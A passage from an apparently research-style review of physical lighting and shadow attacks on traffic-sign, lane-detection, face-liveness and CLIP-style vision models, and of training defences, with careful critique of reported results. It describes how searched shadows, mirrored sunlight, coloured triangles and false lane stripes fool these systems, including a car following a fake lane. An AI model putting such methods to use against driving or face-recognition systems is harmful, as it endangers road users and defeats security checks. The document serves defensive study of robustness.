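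For the outdoor trial, the researchers used a piece of cardboard to cast the chosen shadow on a US 25 mph sign in daylight, and filmed the sign while moving towards it. The network misclassified all 220 frames, labelling 95.91% of them as a 35 mph sign. The researchers then filmed four US speed limit signs in a dark stairwell, using a torch in place of the sun and recording 100 frames per sign. The network misclassified every frame of three signs and 95% of the frames of the fourth. For each sign, the most common wrong label accounted for between 71% and 93% of the frames, so a majority vote across frames would also have been wrong.

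All five videos show US speed limit signs, and neighbouring frames in each video are almost identical, so the 620 frames are closer to five observations than to 620. Zhong and colleagues also report no videos of the same signs without the shadow, or with the cardboard in an arbitrary place, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the search and how much any strong shadow would have caused. The attack did work on real signs despite the flaws in the simulated shadow.

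The attack needs one strong light source. In poor light a shadow is faint and k is close to 1, and when there are several lamps, each one lights the shadows cast by the others. The attacker also cannot choose the wrong label in advance. Zhong and colleagues think this is because darkening a region can shift an image in only a few directions. The second search tries to keep the network's output at a wrong label that it has already produced, but an attacker who wanted a stop sign to be classified as a particular speed limit could not rely on getting that label.

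### One shadow for a whole approach

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, designed their search from the start to find shadows that persist over many frames. GTSRB contains sequences of 30 frames, each recorded as a car approached one sign. The attack places a shadow with the same shape and darkness on all 30 frames, gradually enlarging it. An opacity between 0.1 and 0.7 sets the darkness, which corresponds to a k between 0.9 and 0.3. The attack also blurs the shadow's edges slightly to make them look natural.

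A genetic algorithm searches for the shadow. It starts with random shadows, keeps the better half, and creates new ones by mixing and slightly altering those it kept. The score includes the classifier's confidence and an attention term. For the attention term, a second network, fine-tuned on the same kind of signs, maps the parts of the image that most influence its own processing, and the search favours shadows that change this map a lot.

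The researchers ran the attack on about 196 sequences, the 15% that they had held back from training. The classifier was 97.3% accurate without shadows. The researchers counted an attack on a sequence as successful if the classifier misread at least a set number of its 30 frames.

| Frames misread, at least | Triangle, no attention term | Triangle, with attention term | Four-sided shape, no attention term | Four-sided shape, with attention term |
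|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 30 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 70.4% | 87.5% |
| 27 of 30 | 50.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| 29 of 30 | 40.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 56.9% |

With the attention term, a single triangle can win a majority vote on about five sequences in six, but it fools the classifier for nearly the whole approach on only about half. The latter rate is well below the 90% that Zhong and colleagues reached on single German signs, although the networks and the range of k differ.

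The table may overstate the benefit of the attention term. According to the published formula, the search keeps the shadows with the lowest loss, but the classification part of that loss is lowest when the classifier is confident of the correct label. Without the attention term, a search that followed this formula would favour harmless shadows and succeed only by chance. The formula may contain a misprint, but if the program follows it as printed, the comparison exaggerates the gain from attention.

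The growing shadow also behaves unlike a real one. The researchers cropped every frame to the sign and resized it, so the sign always fills the picture. A real shadow would stay the same size relative to the sign during the few seconds of an approach, but theirs can grow by two thirds. They tested the attack only on edited images, not with a camera.

### Lane markings and complete sign detectors

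In all of these attacks, the classifier receives a sign that a person or program has already located. For the outdoor video, Zhong and colleagues drew a box around the sign by hand in each frame. A car must first find the sign in the whole scene, and a shadow may or may not make that step fail.

Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, tested two systems that find and label signs on road video from Belgium. To represent shadows, they overlaid dark vertical stripes at five strengths, which they did not optimise against either system. The stripes were one of twelve conditions, along with rain, haze, blur and a dirty lens. Severe conditions lowered precision, the share of detections that were correct, by 29% on average, and recall, the share of signs found, by 68%. These averages cover more than shadows, and the stripes formed a regular pattern,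 so the results are weak evidence of how a single shadow edge across a number would affect detection.

Lane detection software searches the whole road for markings, so it has no cropping step. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, a 2024 paper revised in 2026, describes an attack that uses a bright stripe inside a shadow. The stripe forms where sunlight passes through a gap in the object casting the shadow, and it looks like a painted line. A genetic algorithm searched over the stripe's length, width, angle and distance from the real marking, and found settings that fooled three detectors at once. The most reliable stripes were about as wide as a real marking, more than ten metres long and nearly parallel to the lane.

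The researchers then connected OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, to a driving simulator to test how a car would respond. One false stripe was not enough to misdirect the car, because the software used the kerb or the real markings instead. Two parallel stripes formed a complete false lane, and at a length of 35 metres they caused a safety violation in an average of 93.33% of runs across three scenarios and five speeds.

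On a miniature road, brighter stripes misled the system sooner. In a single full-size trial on private ground, a car running OpenPilot followed the false lane into cardboard barriers. As with the speed limit signs, this shows that the effect can occur outside a simulation, but not how often it does.

One experiment in the paper also tested the cause by reducing the contrast between the stripes that had fooled a detector and the surrounding shade, leaving the stripes' shape and position unchanged. The false lane disappeared in 99.3%, 99.1% and 84.4% of cases for the three detectors. The same adjustment to a nearby patch of road removed the false lane in at most 18.1% of cases. The detectors were reacting to the contrast itself, which any gap in a shadow can produce.

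### How often chance produces a harmful shadow

An attack success rate of 90% means that nine signs in ten have at least one harmful triangle, but it does not measure what share of all possible triangles are harmful. Judging the danger of ordinary shadows also requires the error rate under randomly placed shadows. Zhong and colleagues generated random shadows to retrain their networks, but did not report how often such shadows cause errors in a network without that training. *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022) also tests its defence against shadows found by search.

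Both datasets include signs with natural shadows, and the networks misread 1.0% of the untouched German images and 0.37% of the untouched US ones. These error rates are upper limits on how often natural shadows caused a misreading. The limits do not cover signs in deep shade, which the researchers removed, or roads where the shadows look different from those in the training data. Etim and Szefer add a little evidence that natural changes of light rarely cause errors. Their network correctly read three older Street View pictures of each of their five signs, but Street View cars mostly drive on clear days.

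A simulation by Zhong and colleagues shows that a shadow can fool a network for only a short time. They placed eight German speed limit signs in a virtual scene, facing south at a latitude of 45 degrees, each with a fixed object one metre in front of it. They designed each object's shadow to fool the network at 8:30 in the morning, then recalculated the shadow for every second between 8:25 and 8:35. The errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes, depending on the sign.

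In the paper's detailed example, the network classified a 30 sign correctly until 8:28:07. It then classified the sign as 80 for two minutes and as 20 for another 46 seconds, before returning to the correct answer. The sun moves less than 0.7 degrees across the sky in that time. If the shadow caused no other errors that day, the sign would be at risk for about 0.4% of twelve hours of daylight, even though the shadow came from a search designed to make the effect last. The same object would cast nearly the same shadow at 8:30 the next morning. But around the equinoxes the sun's path shifts by about 0.4 degrees a day, so a shadow this sensitive might stop causing errors within days.

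Natural shadows on signs also tend to have softer edges than simulated ones. The sun is about half a degree wide, which blurs a shadow's edge by roughly one centimetre for every metre between the object and the sign. A branch ten metres away casts a shadow with an edge about nine centimetres wide, or 15% of the width of a 60-centimetre sign. Soft shadows can still work as attacks, as those of MohajerAnsari and colleagues did, but those shadows were also chosen by a search.

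Accidental shadows are a more serious danger in lane detection, because long straight shadows are common on roads and resemble lane lines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LanEvil*, built simulated roads with the shadows of streetlights, fences, rails and overhead wires. They chose these shadows for that resemblance, but did not optimise them against any detector. Five detectors lost an average of 7.39 percentage points in accuracy, more than under road damage, traffic or reflections. The researchers then drove real routes repeatedly and picked out photographs with the same kinds of shadow. One detector trained on real roads lost 13.55% in accuracy on these, compared with normal scenes. They selected the photographs by hand, so this loss applies to roads with conspicuous shadows, not to a year of driving on average.

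*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* reports how often bright stripes fooled lane detectors and estimates how often sunlight could produce such stripes. Of 2,000 stripes of various shapes and positions, all at the highest brightness setting, 403 fooled one detector, 263 another and 211 the third, or between 11% and 20%. The researchers do not explain how they chose the 2,000 stripes. They also used five years of weather data from five US cities to estimate how often direct sun would be strong enough, and low enough, for a raised object to cast a shadow at least 25 metres long. The result was 2% to 4% of daylight for an object five metres up, and 9% to 17% for one ten metres up. These shares assume that a suitable object stands beside the road.

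The evidence suggests that a car rarely encounters a harmful shadow on a sign during any one drive, but a fleet passes so many signs that it could still encounter many. If, hypothetically, one sign in 100,000 had such a shadow when a car passed, a fleet that passed ten million signs a day would encounter a hundred a day. To measure the actual rate, researchers would have to photograph many signs at random times over a year and compare a classifier's errors on the shaded signs with its errors on the same signs in full sun.

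## Attacks that add a beam, reflection or lamp

Sunlight reflected off an office window can put a bright patch on a traffic sign. The obvious way to simulate this patch is to run the shadow model in reverse, multiplying the lightness of the pixels by a number above 1. In *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared this simulation with a photograph of a real patch. The simulation lacked the change in saturation (how vivid a colour looks) in the red parts of the sign and the visible reflection on the black parts.

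The first effect occurs because a pixel value cannot exceed 255. If a red pixel has values of 200 for red and 40 each for green and blue, doubling the light should give 400, 80 and 80, but the red value stops at 255. Red drops from five times the value of each other colour to about three times, so the pixel looks paler.

The other cause is gloss. A shiny coating reflects part of the beam before it reaches the pigment, which adds about the same amount of light whatever the colour underneath. If the beam doubles the light and the coating adds 50, a black pixel with a value of 10 rises to 70, which is dark grey, instead of 20. Gloss depends on the material, so two signs that look alike in ordinary light can look different under the same beam.

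### A round spot on a traffic sign

Hsiao and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, called a generator, to predict how added light changes a sign's appearance. The generator takes a photograph of an unlit sign and a mask marking where the light should fall, and outputs the change to add to each pixel. Training reduces the average squared difference between the generator's picture and a picture of the same sign with light on it.

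The standard sign datasets contain no such pairs, so the researchers made their own. They chose four images of each type of sign, adjusted the colours by hand until a patch looked like light, and produced 100 versions of each image with patches of random size and position. In the tests on these datasets, the generator therefore imitates hand-made edits rather than measured light. For their outdoor trial, the researchers filmed real signs with and without a beam.

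Hsiao and colleagues' black-box attack varies the position and radius of a circle. It estimates gradients from small trial changes, a method that Zhong and colleagues had given up on for shadows because the gradients kept vanishing or exploding. Hsiao and colleagues handled vanishing gradients by restarting the search from a random point whenever the gradient was close to zero. In their comparison, the method began slightly behind particle swarm optimisation and overtook it as the number of queries grew.

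They attacked two networks for German signs, using the GTSRB dataset, and two for US signs, using LISA. They sorted the images by average lightness on a scale from 0 to 100. Images between 10 and 30 counted as night and images above 60 as day, so a sign in deep shade at noon could count as night. The table shows the results after 120 queries.

| Network | Accuracy before attack, day | Accuracy before attack, night | Attack success, day | Attack success, night |
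|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, network 1 | 91.5% | 93.3% | 65.1% | 94.2% |
| German signs, network 2 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 60.9% | 93.4% |
| US signs, network 1 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| US signs, network 2 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 73.0% | 98.8% |

In Hsiao and colleagues' table, the attack on US network 2 succeeded on 73.0% of day images and 98.8% of night images, the highest rate of all. This contradicts their statement that night images made the German networks easier to fool but not the US ones. Only US network 1 comes close to that pattern, with a rise of 5 points. They suggest that LISA contains many night images, which would have made the US networks more robust in the dark. But both US networks learned from LISA, so its night images should have helped both, although the two may not have trained on exactly the same images, since network 1 came from earlier work.

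The German networks were also slightly more accurate on unaltered night images than on day images. If their training data did lack night images, this had not reduced their accuracy at night when there was no attack.

Contrast may be a better explanation. Suppose a spot of light adds 60 to every pixel it covers. A white background with a value of 190 rises to 250 and becomes about a third brighter. On a dark image, the same background might have a value of 30, so it rises to 90 and becomes three times as bright. The edge of the spot can then stand out more than the print on the sign. This would make every network easier to fool on dark images, which matches the table, but it does not explain why the rise for US network 1 was so small. Training the same network twice, with and without LISA's night images, could test the role of the training data.

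The US networks probably also had little training on strong light by day. LISA contains no sun glare, according to *GLARE* (2022), a dataset of traffic signs photographed in glare from a low sun.

The number of queries gives a rough idea of how common harmful spots are. On night images, the attack fooled German network 1 with 40 queries 93.8% of the time. If the search were no better than drawing circles at random, and every sign were equally easy to fool, about 7% of all circles would have to be harmful to reach that rate. On day images the rate was 50.4%, which would require less than 2%. The true shares could be quite different, because the search uses the slopes and some signs are easier to fool than others. A test with one random circle per sign would measure these shares directly.

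Accidental reflections are also rarely perfect circles, and shape affects how often the attack works. In a separate test on 100 images from each dataset, circles fooled the US network on 63.2% of images and triangles on 29.5%. For German signs, the rates were 81.3% and 68.8%. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that circles work well partly because perfect circles of light are rare in the training images. If so, an irregular patch of reflected sun would be less dangerous than these results imply.

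In the outdoor trial, the researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto four campus signs by day, and lit the same signs with a torch at night. The classifier misread all four signs both times. The researchers did not test a beam aimed at an arbitrary part of the sign for comparison. They also suggest that a car's own headlights could cause such errors, but the torch is weak evidence for this. Headlights spread their light over the whole sign, and regulations limit how strong that light can be at the height of a sign. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) cites a limit of about 22 lux at a height of two metres and a distance of nine metres, which a strong torch can exceed several times over.

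### Coloured light on objects and faces

An attacker can also choose the colour of the light. In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) reflected sunlight onto six printed photographs through a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out that shaped the light. Three standard image classifiers read all six prints correctly without the added light. Each classifier misread 81.25% of the 48 pictures taken with the light, one for each print in each of eight colours. Since the 48 pictures show only six scenes, the rate could be quite different for another set of photographs.

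Coloured room light can defeat the check that many face recognition systems run first to tell a live person from a printed photograph. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) varied only the strengths of red, green and blue light to find a colour that makes this check accept a print. In their best physical set-up, the check accepted 96% of the prints, compared with 7% under ordinary light.

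Cao and colleagues could not run the search on commercial systems, so they tried randomly chosen colours on two, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of the photographs. The lower rates may be due to the random colours, better checks, or both. The attack probably works by hiding small differences in colour between skin and printed paper. A liveness check needs those differences, so training it to ignore the colour of the light could make it worse at telling a live face from a printed photograph.

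### Models that caption pictures and answer questions

The sign classifiers in these studies are small networks with a few dozen labels. Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested Hsiao and colleagues' round spot on four much larger CLIP models, using 300 photographs of everyday things such as dogs, pizzas and buses. The spot had almost no effect. Their own illumination transformation attack, which relights the whole photograph with three soft-edged spots, had a much larger effect. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) then attacked the same models on the same photographs with a single coloured triangle. The table shows the accuracy of each model.

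| CLIP model | No attack | Round spot | Three lights, random | Three lights, searched | Coloured triangle, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 94% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 97% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 97% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

The round spot may have so little effect partly because Liu, Ruan and colleagues kept settings designed for traffic signs and changed only the model under attack.

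The three lights in their own attack have twelve parameters in all. The evolution strategy scores each setting on how low CLIP's confidence in the correct label is and how closely the relit picture resembles the original. It also penalizes settings that place two lights too close together, since otherwise all three might merge into one. The search takes about 40 minutes of GPU time per photograph.

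Across the four models, the accuracy lost under random lights is between 36% and 62% of that lost under the full attack. Liu, Ruan and colleagues also gave the relit pictures to six models that write captions and answer questions, including versions of LLaVA and BLIP-2, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. On average, the six models answered 60% of questions correctly on the original photographs, 51% under random lights and 38% under lights found by search. Scores for how well the captions matched the scene fell from 75% on the originals to 68% under random lights and 61% under lights found by search.

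The coloured triangle lowered the averages further, to 14% for answers and 53% for captions. Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for the centre of a circle, one for its radius, three for the positions of the corners on the circle, and three for the colour. The radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers at most about 5% of a square picture. A genetic algorithm tests 50 triangles per round for up to 200 rounds, or up to 10,000 tries per photograph, compared with 4,000 for the three lights. It favours triangles that lower the confidence in the correct label and spread that confidence over many wrong labels.

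Zhao and colleagues did not test random triangles, so their results do not show how much the search contributed. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, who projected triangles of white light to attack ordinary image classifiers and compared their optimised search with a random one. The random search fooled the classifiers on 81.5% of images and the optimised search on 95.13%. For shapes like these, trying many random positions achieves most of the optimised search's success rate, although a single random triangle would succeed less often than a random search.

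The simulated triangle is also a poor model of a beam. The program lays the colour over the photograph at 50% opacity, which in ordinary image blending averages each pixel's old value with the triangle's colour. A pure blue triangle would change a white pixel's red, green and blue values from 240, 240 and 240 to about 120, 120 and 248. A lamp cannot halve the red and green values, because it only adds light. The search may also choose dark colours, and a dark triangle acts more like a shadow. The accuracies of 11% to 36% therefore measure the effect of a translucent coloured patch more than the effect of a lamp.

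Zhao and colleagues also tested real light. They projected coloured triangles onto household objects with a torch, a coloured sheet and a cut-out, and filmed each scene for five to seven seconds. In frames they selected, one model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and another mistook a backpack for a vase. They report the share of misread frames for individual examples, but no overall success rate.

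The real beams fooled EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP more often than they did OpenAI CLIP, although in simulation OpenAI CLIP had been the easiest of the four models to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest. With so few objects, this could be chance, but it suggests that simulated success rates predict real ones poorly.

### From everyday light to light that only an attacker would make

The most ordinary light in any of these attacks is a lamp at a steady level. One version of the attack in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* keeps a simulated home at a constant brightness, and another switches the lights on or off at critical moments. People often switch lights, but rarely at the moment that would most confuse a robot. The daylight search from 2018, which varies the haze and the position of the sun, is also close to everyday conditions. The sun glare in the *GLARE* photographs is too, and it was not designed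 to fool a model.

Shadows on signs come next. Trees and poles cast them every sunny day, but a sharp-edged triangle in a position that causes a misreading is uncommon and lasts only minutes. Face relighting is hard to rank because it depends on how far the attack is allowed to change the nine lighting coefficients. A small change is like turning towards a window, while a large one can light the face from below, which seldom happens outside a theatre.

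A bright patch on a sign is rarer than a shadow because it needs direct sun and a shiny surface at the right angle. Windows and parked cars produce such patches, though usually with irregular outlines. Scenes with several soft lights, as in the attack by Liu, Ruan and colleagues, are common indoors, but the attack's search can place the lights where no one would hang a lamp.

Strongly coloured light over a whole face is found in bars and in homes with colour-changing bulbs, but rarely at a door with a face scanner. Someone has to aim the spotlight used to disrupt a robot arm in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026). Coloured triangles are even less likely to occur by accident, since someone has to cut out the shape and choose the filter. The pixel-by-pixel light patterns of Yang and colleagues are similarly unlikely, as is near-infrared light aimed at a sign, which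 a camera can record while a driver sees nothing unusual.

Attacks tend to do more damage as their light becomes less natural. When Yang and colleagues tested the model BLIP on questions about photographs, an earlier attack that changes only lightness lowered its accuracy from 86.5% to 79.8%, while their own attack, which uses free patterns, lowered it to 58.3%. Similarly, the coloured triangle harmed CLIP's results more than the three soft lights did. Small sign classifiers are an exception, because a plain shadow already fools them on more than 90% of signs. For larger models, a developer who chooses training examples by attack success rate is likely to select light that is rare in use.

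## Training on worst-case light and shadow, and tests against the same attack

Worst-case lighting training alternates between attacking the model and updating it. Whatever the kind of light, the loop is the same:

1. Take a photograph from the training set.
2. Search the lighting parameters for a setting that gives the current model a high loss.
3. Render the photograph under that setting, with a formula or with a generator that has learned lighting changes from real photographs.
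4. Update the model's weights on the rendered picture, keeping the original label.
5. Do the same for the rest of the training set, then start again with fresh searches, because the weights have changed.

If the search takes 100 queries per image and there are 10,000 images, each epoch (one pass through the training set) needs a million extra model evaluations. Ordinary training needs one evaluation per image plus a backward pass to compute the gradients, which takes roughly as much compute as two more evaluations, so an epoch takes the equivalent of about 30,000 evaluations. Adding the search multiplies the compute by about 34.

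Hsiao and colleagues report that their search with a circle of light takes 7.4 seconds per German sign. At that speed, attacking 10,000 images one after another would take almost 21 hours, and repeating this for 30 epochs would take nearly 26 days. Running many searches in parallel would shorten this, but searching with a triangle of light is slower, at 28.6 seconds per sign.

The search also slows as training succeeds, because harmful settings become harder to find. With full access to the model, a ten-step gradient search would only increase the computation needed for training about elevenfold. This method works for smooth relighting, but not for hard-edged shadows, whose gradients are unreliable.

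### Cheaper substitutes for the full search

Developers have three main ways to reduce the computation, and the first is to attack only some of the images. Searching for the worst-case light or shadow on 500 of the 10,000 images takes 50,000 queries per epoch, but the model then trains on few adversarial images and may memorize them.

They can also run the million-query search once, store the attacked images and reuse them in every epoch. But those images were chosen to fool the model's initial weights, so after a few epochs the model may get all of them right, while a fresh search would still find new failures.

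Drawing the light at random needs no queries, but most random draws are harmless. If 2% of triangular shadows fool a model on a given sign, 50 epochs of random shadows will include about one harmful shadow for that sign, whereas a successful search finds one in every epoch. A compromise is to draw ten random settings and train on the worst, which takes 100,000 queries per epoch.

### Retraining on random shadows

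Zhong and colleagues describe their defence as adversarial training, but they found it too slow to run their shadow search on every image in every epoch. Their program instead adds one shadow with random corners and a random k to each training image per epoch, which makes it random-lighting training. They then ran their shadow search again on the retrained networks, at k = 0.43.

| Network | Accuracy on untouched signs | Attacks that fail | Queries per successful attack |
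|---|---|---|---|
| US signs, original | 99.63% | 1.73% | 91 |
| US signs, retrained | 99.56% | 40.93% | 850 |
| German signs, original | 99.00% | 9.53% | 127 |
| German signs, retrained | 98.91% | 25.57% | 465 |

The training lowers ordinary accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point and makes the attack harder. But the search still causes the retrained networks to misclassify 59% of US signs and 74% of German ones.

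The rise in queries suggests that random shadows may have become much less dangerous than those success rates imply. If the search were no better than chance, harmful triangles would have become about nine times rarer on the US signs where the attack still succeeds, and nearly four times rarer on the German ones. A worst-case test does not measure this improvement as long as one harmful triangle remains. Zhong and colleagues do not report the error rate under random shadows before and after retraining, which would measure it directly. They also trained no network on searched shadows, so the experiment cannot show whether the search would have been worth the extra computation.

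Wang and colleagues also trained on random shadows, but gave the network a fourth input channel alongside red, green and blue. In one version, this channel is a map of the image's edges. In the other, it is a threshold map, where a pixel is white if it is brighter than the weighted average of the three-by-three block around it, and black otherwise.

A shadow barely alters the threshold map because it darkens a pixel and its neighbours together. A pixel with a lightness of 70 in a block that averages 60 is white on the map. A shadow with k = 0.43 lowers the two numbers to 30.1 and 25.8, so the pixel stays white. Only pixels along the shadow's edge are likely to flip.

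At k = 0.43, 76.6% of attacks on German signs failed against networks given the threshold map as an extra channel, and 78.0% failed against networks given the edge map. When Wang and colleagues repeated Zhong and colleagues' training without an extra channel, 28.4% of attacks failed. Accuracy on untouched signs was about 98% with the edge map, roughly one point lower than before. The extra channel may not explain all of the improvement, because the new networks also trained on sheared, rotated and shifted copies of the signs.

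The extra channel in Wang and colleagues' defence lowered the number of successful attacks without making the successful ones slower. Each success took 355 queries with the threshold map and 456 with the edge map, against 465 for the network retrained by Zhong and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report a slowdown because they give the retrained network's count as 126, which is the count for the original German network. They consider their defence too weak for a critical task such as reading road signs.

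### Training on spots of light

Hsiao and colleagues came closer to worst-case training because they trained on pictures that their own search had produced. They do not say whether the search ran once or in every epoch. They compared this training with three methods that clean the input before the network classifies it: JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, and a neural network that removes adversarial noise. The table shows the daytime attack success rate with 120 queries.

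| Network | No defence | JPEG compression | Resizing and padding | Noise removal | Training on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, network 1 | 65% | 61% | 67% | 68% | 18% |
| German signs, network 2 | 61% | 66% | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| US signs, network 1 | 82% | 76% | 76% | 78% | 21% |
| US signs, network 2 | 73% | 68% | 77% | 77% | 12% |

The cleaning methods probably fail because their designers built them to remove faint pixel noise. JPEG compression discards fine detail but keeps something as large as a bright disc on a sign. A cleaning method designed for light can do better. SafeSign, the defence in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), repaints damaged parts of the picture and improved the accuracy of three sign recognisers under light patches by an average of 54.8%. But repainting involves guesswork, and SafeSign might paint in the wrong digit where the light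 has washed one out.

After training, between 79% and 88% of Hsiao and colleagues' attacks failed, compared with 26% and 41% of Zhong and colleagues'. The search may not explain this difference, because the two tests are hard to compare. Hsiao and colleagues' circles have three parameters and Zhong and colleagues' triangles have six, so a model has fewer kinds of circle to learn.

The limit on queries matters even more. Hsiao and colleagues stopped each attack at 120 queries because more queries hardly helped against the undefended networks, but more might help a good deal against retrained ones. Zhong and colleagues retrained their networks on random shadows, and successful attacks on those networks took an average of 465 queries for German signs and 850 for US signs. If those successes had arrived at a steady rate, a limit of 120 queries would have cut the attack success rate from 74% to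 about 17% on German signs and from 59% to about 8% on US signs. Those rates are as low as the ones Hsiao and colleagues obtained. The real cut would be smaller, because a search usually fools the easiest signs early, but the comparison still gives little reason to think that worst-case training did better than training on random shadows.

Hsiao and colleagues did not train a control network on randomly placed spots, which could have settled this. They appear to have rerun the attack on the trained networks, since they give its success with 120 queries under each defence. They do not report accuracy on untouched signs after training, or any defence results at night, when the original attack worked better.

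### The dark and shaded signs left out

Both teams removed many images of signs in natural shade, which would have been an obvious test for these retrained networks. Zhong and colleagues left out every sign whose average lightness was below 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 47 out of 100, and Wang and colleagues used the same cut-off. An average real shadow multiplies lightness by 0.43, so even a pure white sign completely in shade would fall to 43 out of 100. The cut-off therefore excludes signs wholly in an average shadow, unless the camera compensated with a longer exposure. A half-shaded sign can still pass. For example, a sign with a lightness of 70 in its sunlit half and 30 in its shaded half has an average of 50.

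Hsiao and colleagues would exclude that half-shaded sign, because their day and night groups leave out images with an average lightness below 10 or between 30 and 60. The middle range probably includes many signs at dusk, under heavy cloud or in light shade. They report defence results only for images with an average lightness above 60.

The exclusions make some sense for measuring an attack. A simulated shadow adds little to a sign that is already dark. Hsiao and colleagues also point out that networks have low confidence on very dark images, which makes them easy to fool. They also could not tell white signs in poor light from dark signs in good light in the middle range. But the excluded images are among the most useful in the dataset for measuring a defence. Running the original and retrained networks on them without an attack would have tested whether the training helps with natural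 shade.

### Tests with attacks made for another network

Newer defences are often tested on attacked pictures found by a search against a different network, which is a weaker test. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) trained sign classifiers without any attacked images. A vision-language model described each kind of sign in words, for example as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A text encoder turned each description into a list of numbers, and training moved the classifier's internal representation of each photograph closer to the list for the correct sign. A second term in the loss used the similarity between the names of the signs. The finished classifier needs no text and runs at its usual speed.

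Their method, LAMDA, improved accuracy under shadows by 3.3 to 12.5 percentage points on German signs and by 4.5 to 10.2 points on US signs, across four network designs. Under spots of light, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 13.2 points. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, accuracy under shadows fell 6.4 points below that of ordinary training, so the content of the descriptions seems to matter. LAMDA's accuracy on untouched German signs is 99.99% for all four designs, which is a reason for caution because it is surprisingly high for a dataset with many small and blurred images.

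All the shadows and spots in this test came from searches against two fixed networks, and such attacks are much stronger when the search targets the network being tested. A ResNet-18 with no defence classified 61.4% of German signs correctly under these shadows, while the network that Zhong and colleagues attacked directly withstood only 9.5% of attacks. LAMDA raised the ResNet-18's accuracy to 73.9%, but an attacker who searched against the LAMDA network itself might bring it down much further. MohajerAnsari and colleagues left tests of such direct attacks to future work. They compared LAMDA with nine other defences but not with adversarial training, so it is unclear which of the two works better.

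An earlier paper from the same group did include adversarial training. *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) tested two conventional sign classifiers under shadows. Adversarial training raised accuracy on shadowed signs but lowered it on untouched ones. A YOLOv5 classifier's accuracy rose from 56% to 69% on shadowed signs and fell from 95% to 74% on untouched signs. For a small vision transformer, the changes were from 23% to 60% and from about 96% to 68%, respectively.

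With those numbers, the trained YOLOv5 classifier makes fewer mistakes overall than before only if more than about 60% of the signs have such a shadow. For the transformer, the break-even point is about 43%. On a normal road, both would make more mistakes than before. It is unclear why this training lowered accuracy by over 20 points when training on random shadows lowered it by less than a tenth of a point for Zhong and colleagues. MohajerAnsari and colleagues do not specify which attack they used for training.

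They recommend vision-language models instead. Without adversarial training, six such models fine-tuned to read signs were still 80% to 87% accurate under shadows. However, the researchers seem to have tested every model on the same shadowed pictures, in which case none of the shadows were chosen to fool these six. Zhao and colleagues point out that most light attacks target conventional convolutional networks. When they searched for lighting that would fool CLIP, they got it to mislabel most photographs. So vision-language models may still be vulnerable to light chosen to fool them, even if they resist shadows chosen to fool other networks.

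### From one kind of attack to another

A developer can't train against every possible attack, so it matters whether training on one kind of change protects against others. Wang and colleagues tested their shadow-trained networks against two attacks that alter pixels directly. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step along the gradient and here changes each pixel by at most 0.7% of the brightness range. The share of these attacks that failed rose from 37.4% for the original network to 85.3% after training on shadows, and to about 91% with an edge map as well. Against the slower Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that flips the label, the share rose only from 2.4% to 16.9%. (The paper's caption calls these numbers attack success rates, but they only make sense as shares of attacks that fail.)

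Training on shadows seems to give good protection against a weak pixel attack but little against a strong one. The training set also included rotated and shifted copies, and no network was trained on those copies alone, so some of this protection may come from them.

Training on pictures with random noise and blur does not necessarily protect against shadows. In the comparison of LAMDA with other defences, this training lowered accuracy on German signs under shadows by 13 to 23 points for all four network designs, and lowered accuracy on untouched signs by 2 to 7 points. On US signs under shadows, accuracy changed by less than a point for three of the designs and fell by 23 points for the fourth.

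The most useful experiment on light would be to train on shadows and test on bright spots, and the reverse. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Hsiao and colleagues did this. Khan and colleagues attacked the same classifiers with both shadows and light patches, and proposed adding targeted examples to the training data. Training on one seems likely to give some protection against the other, because a shadow and a bright spot both put a false edge across the sign. But a bright spot also changes the sign's colours in ways that training only on shadows would not cover.

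The strength of an attack matters as well as its type. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested adversarially trained models against 32 attacks on photographs from 100 categories, and recommends testing a wide range of attack types and strengths. Zhong and colleagues report results for their retrained networks only at k = 0.43. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training on German signs and varied the darkness of the shadows, 55.3% of attacks failed at k = 0.70 but only 15.9% at k = 0.20, even though the training had included shadows of random darkness.

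## When worst-case training should carry over to natural light

A network that classifies a sign correctly under every shadow in its perturbation set will also do so under any real shadow in the set. This is the theoretical reason to expect worst-case training to transfer to natural light. If the set contains every natural change of light, the worst-case error over the set is an upper bound on the error in natural light.

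### The containment argument

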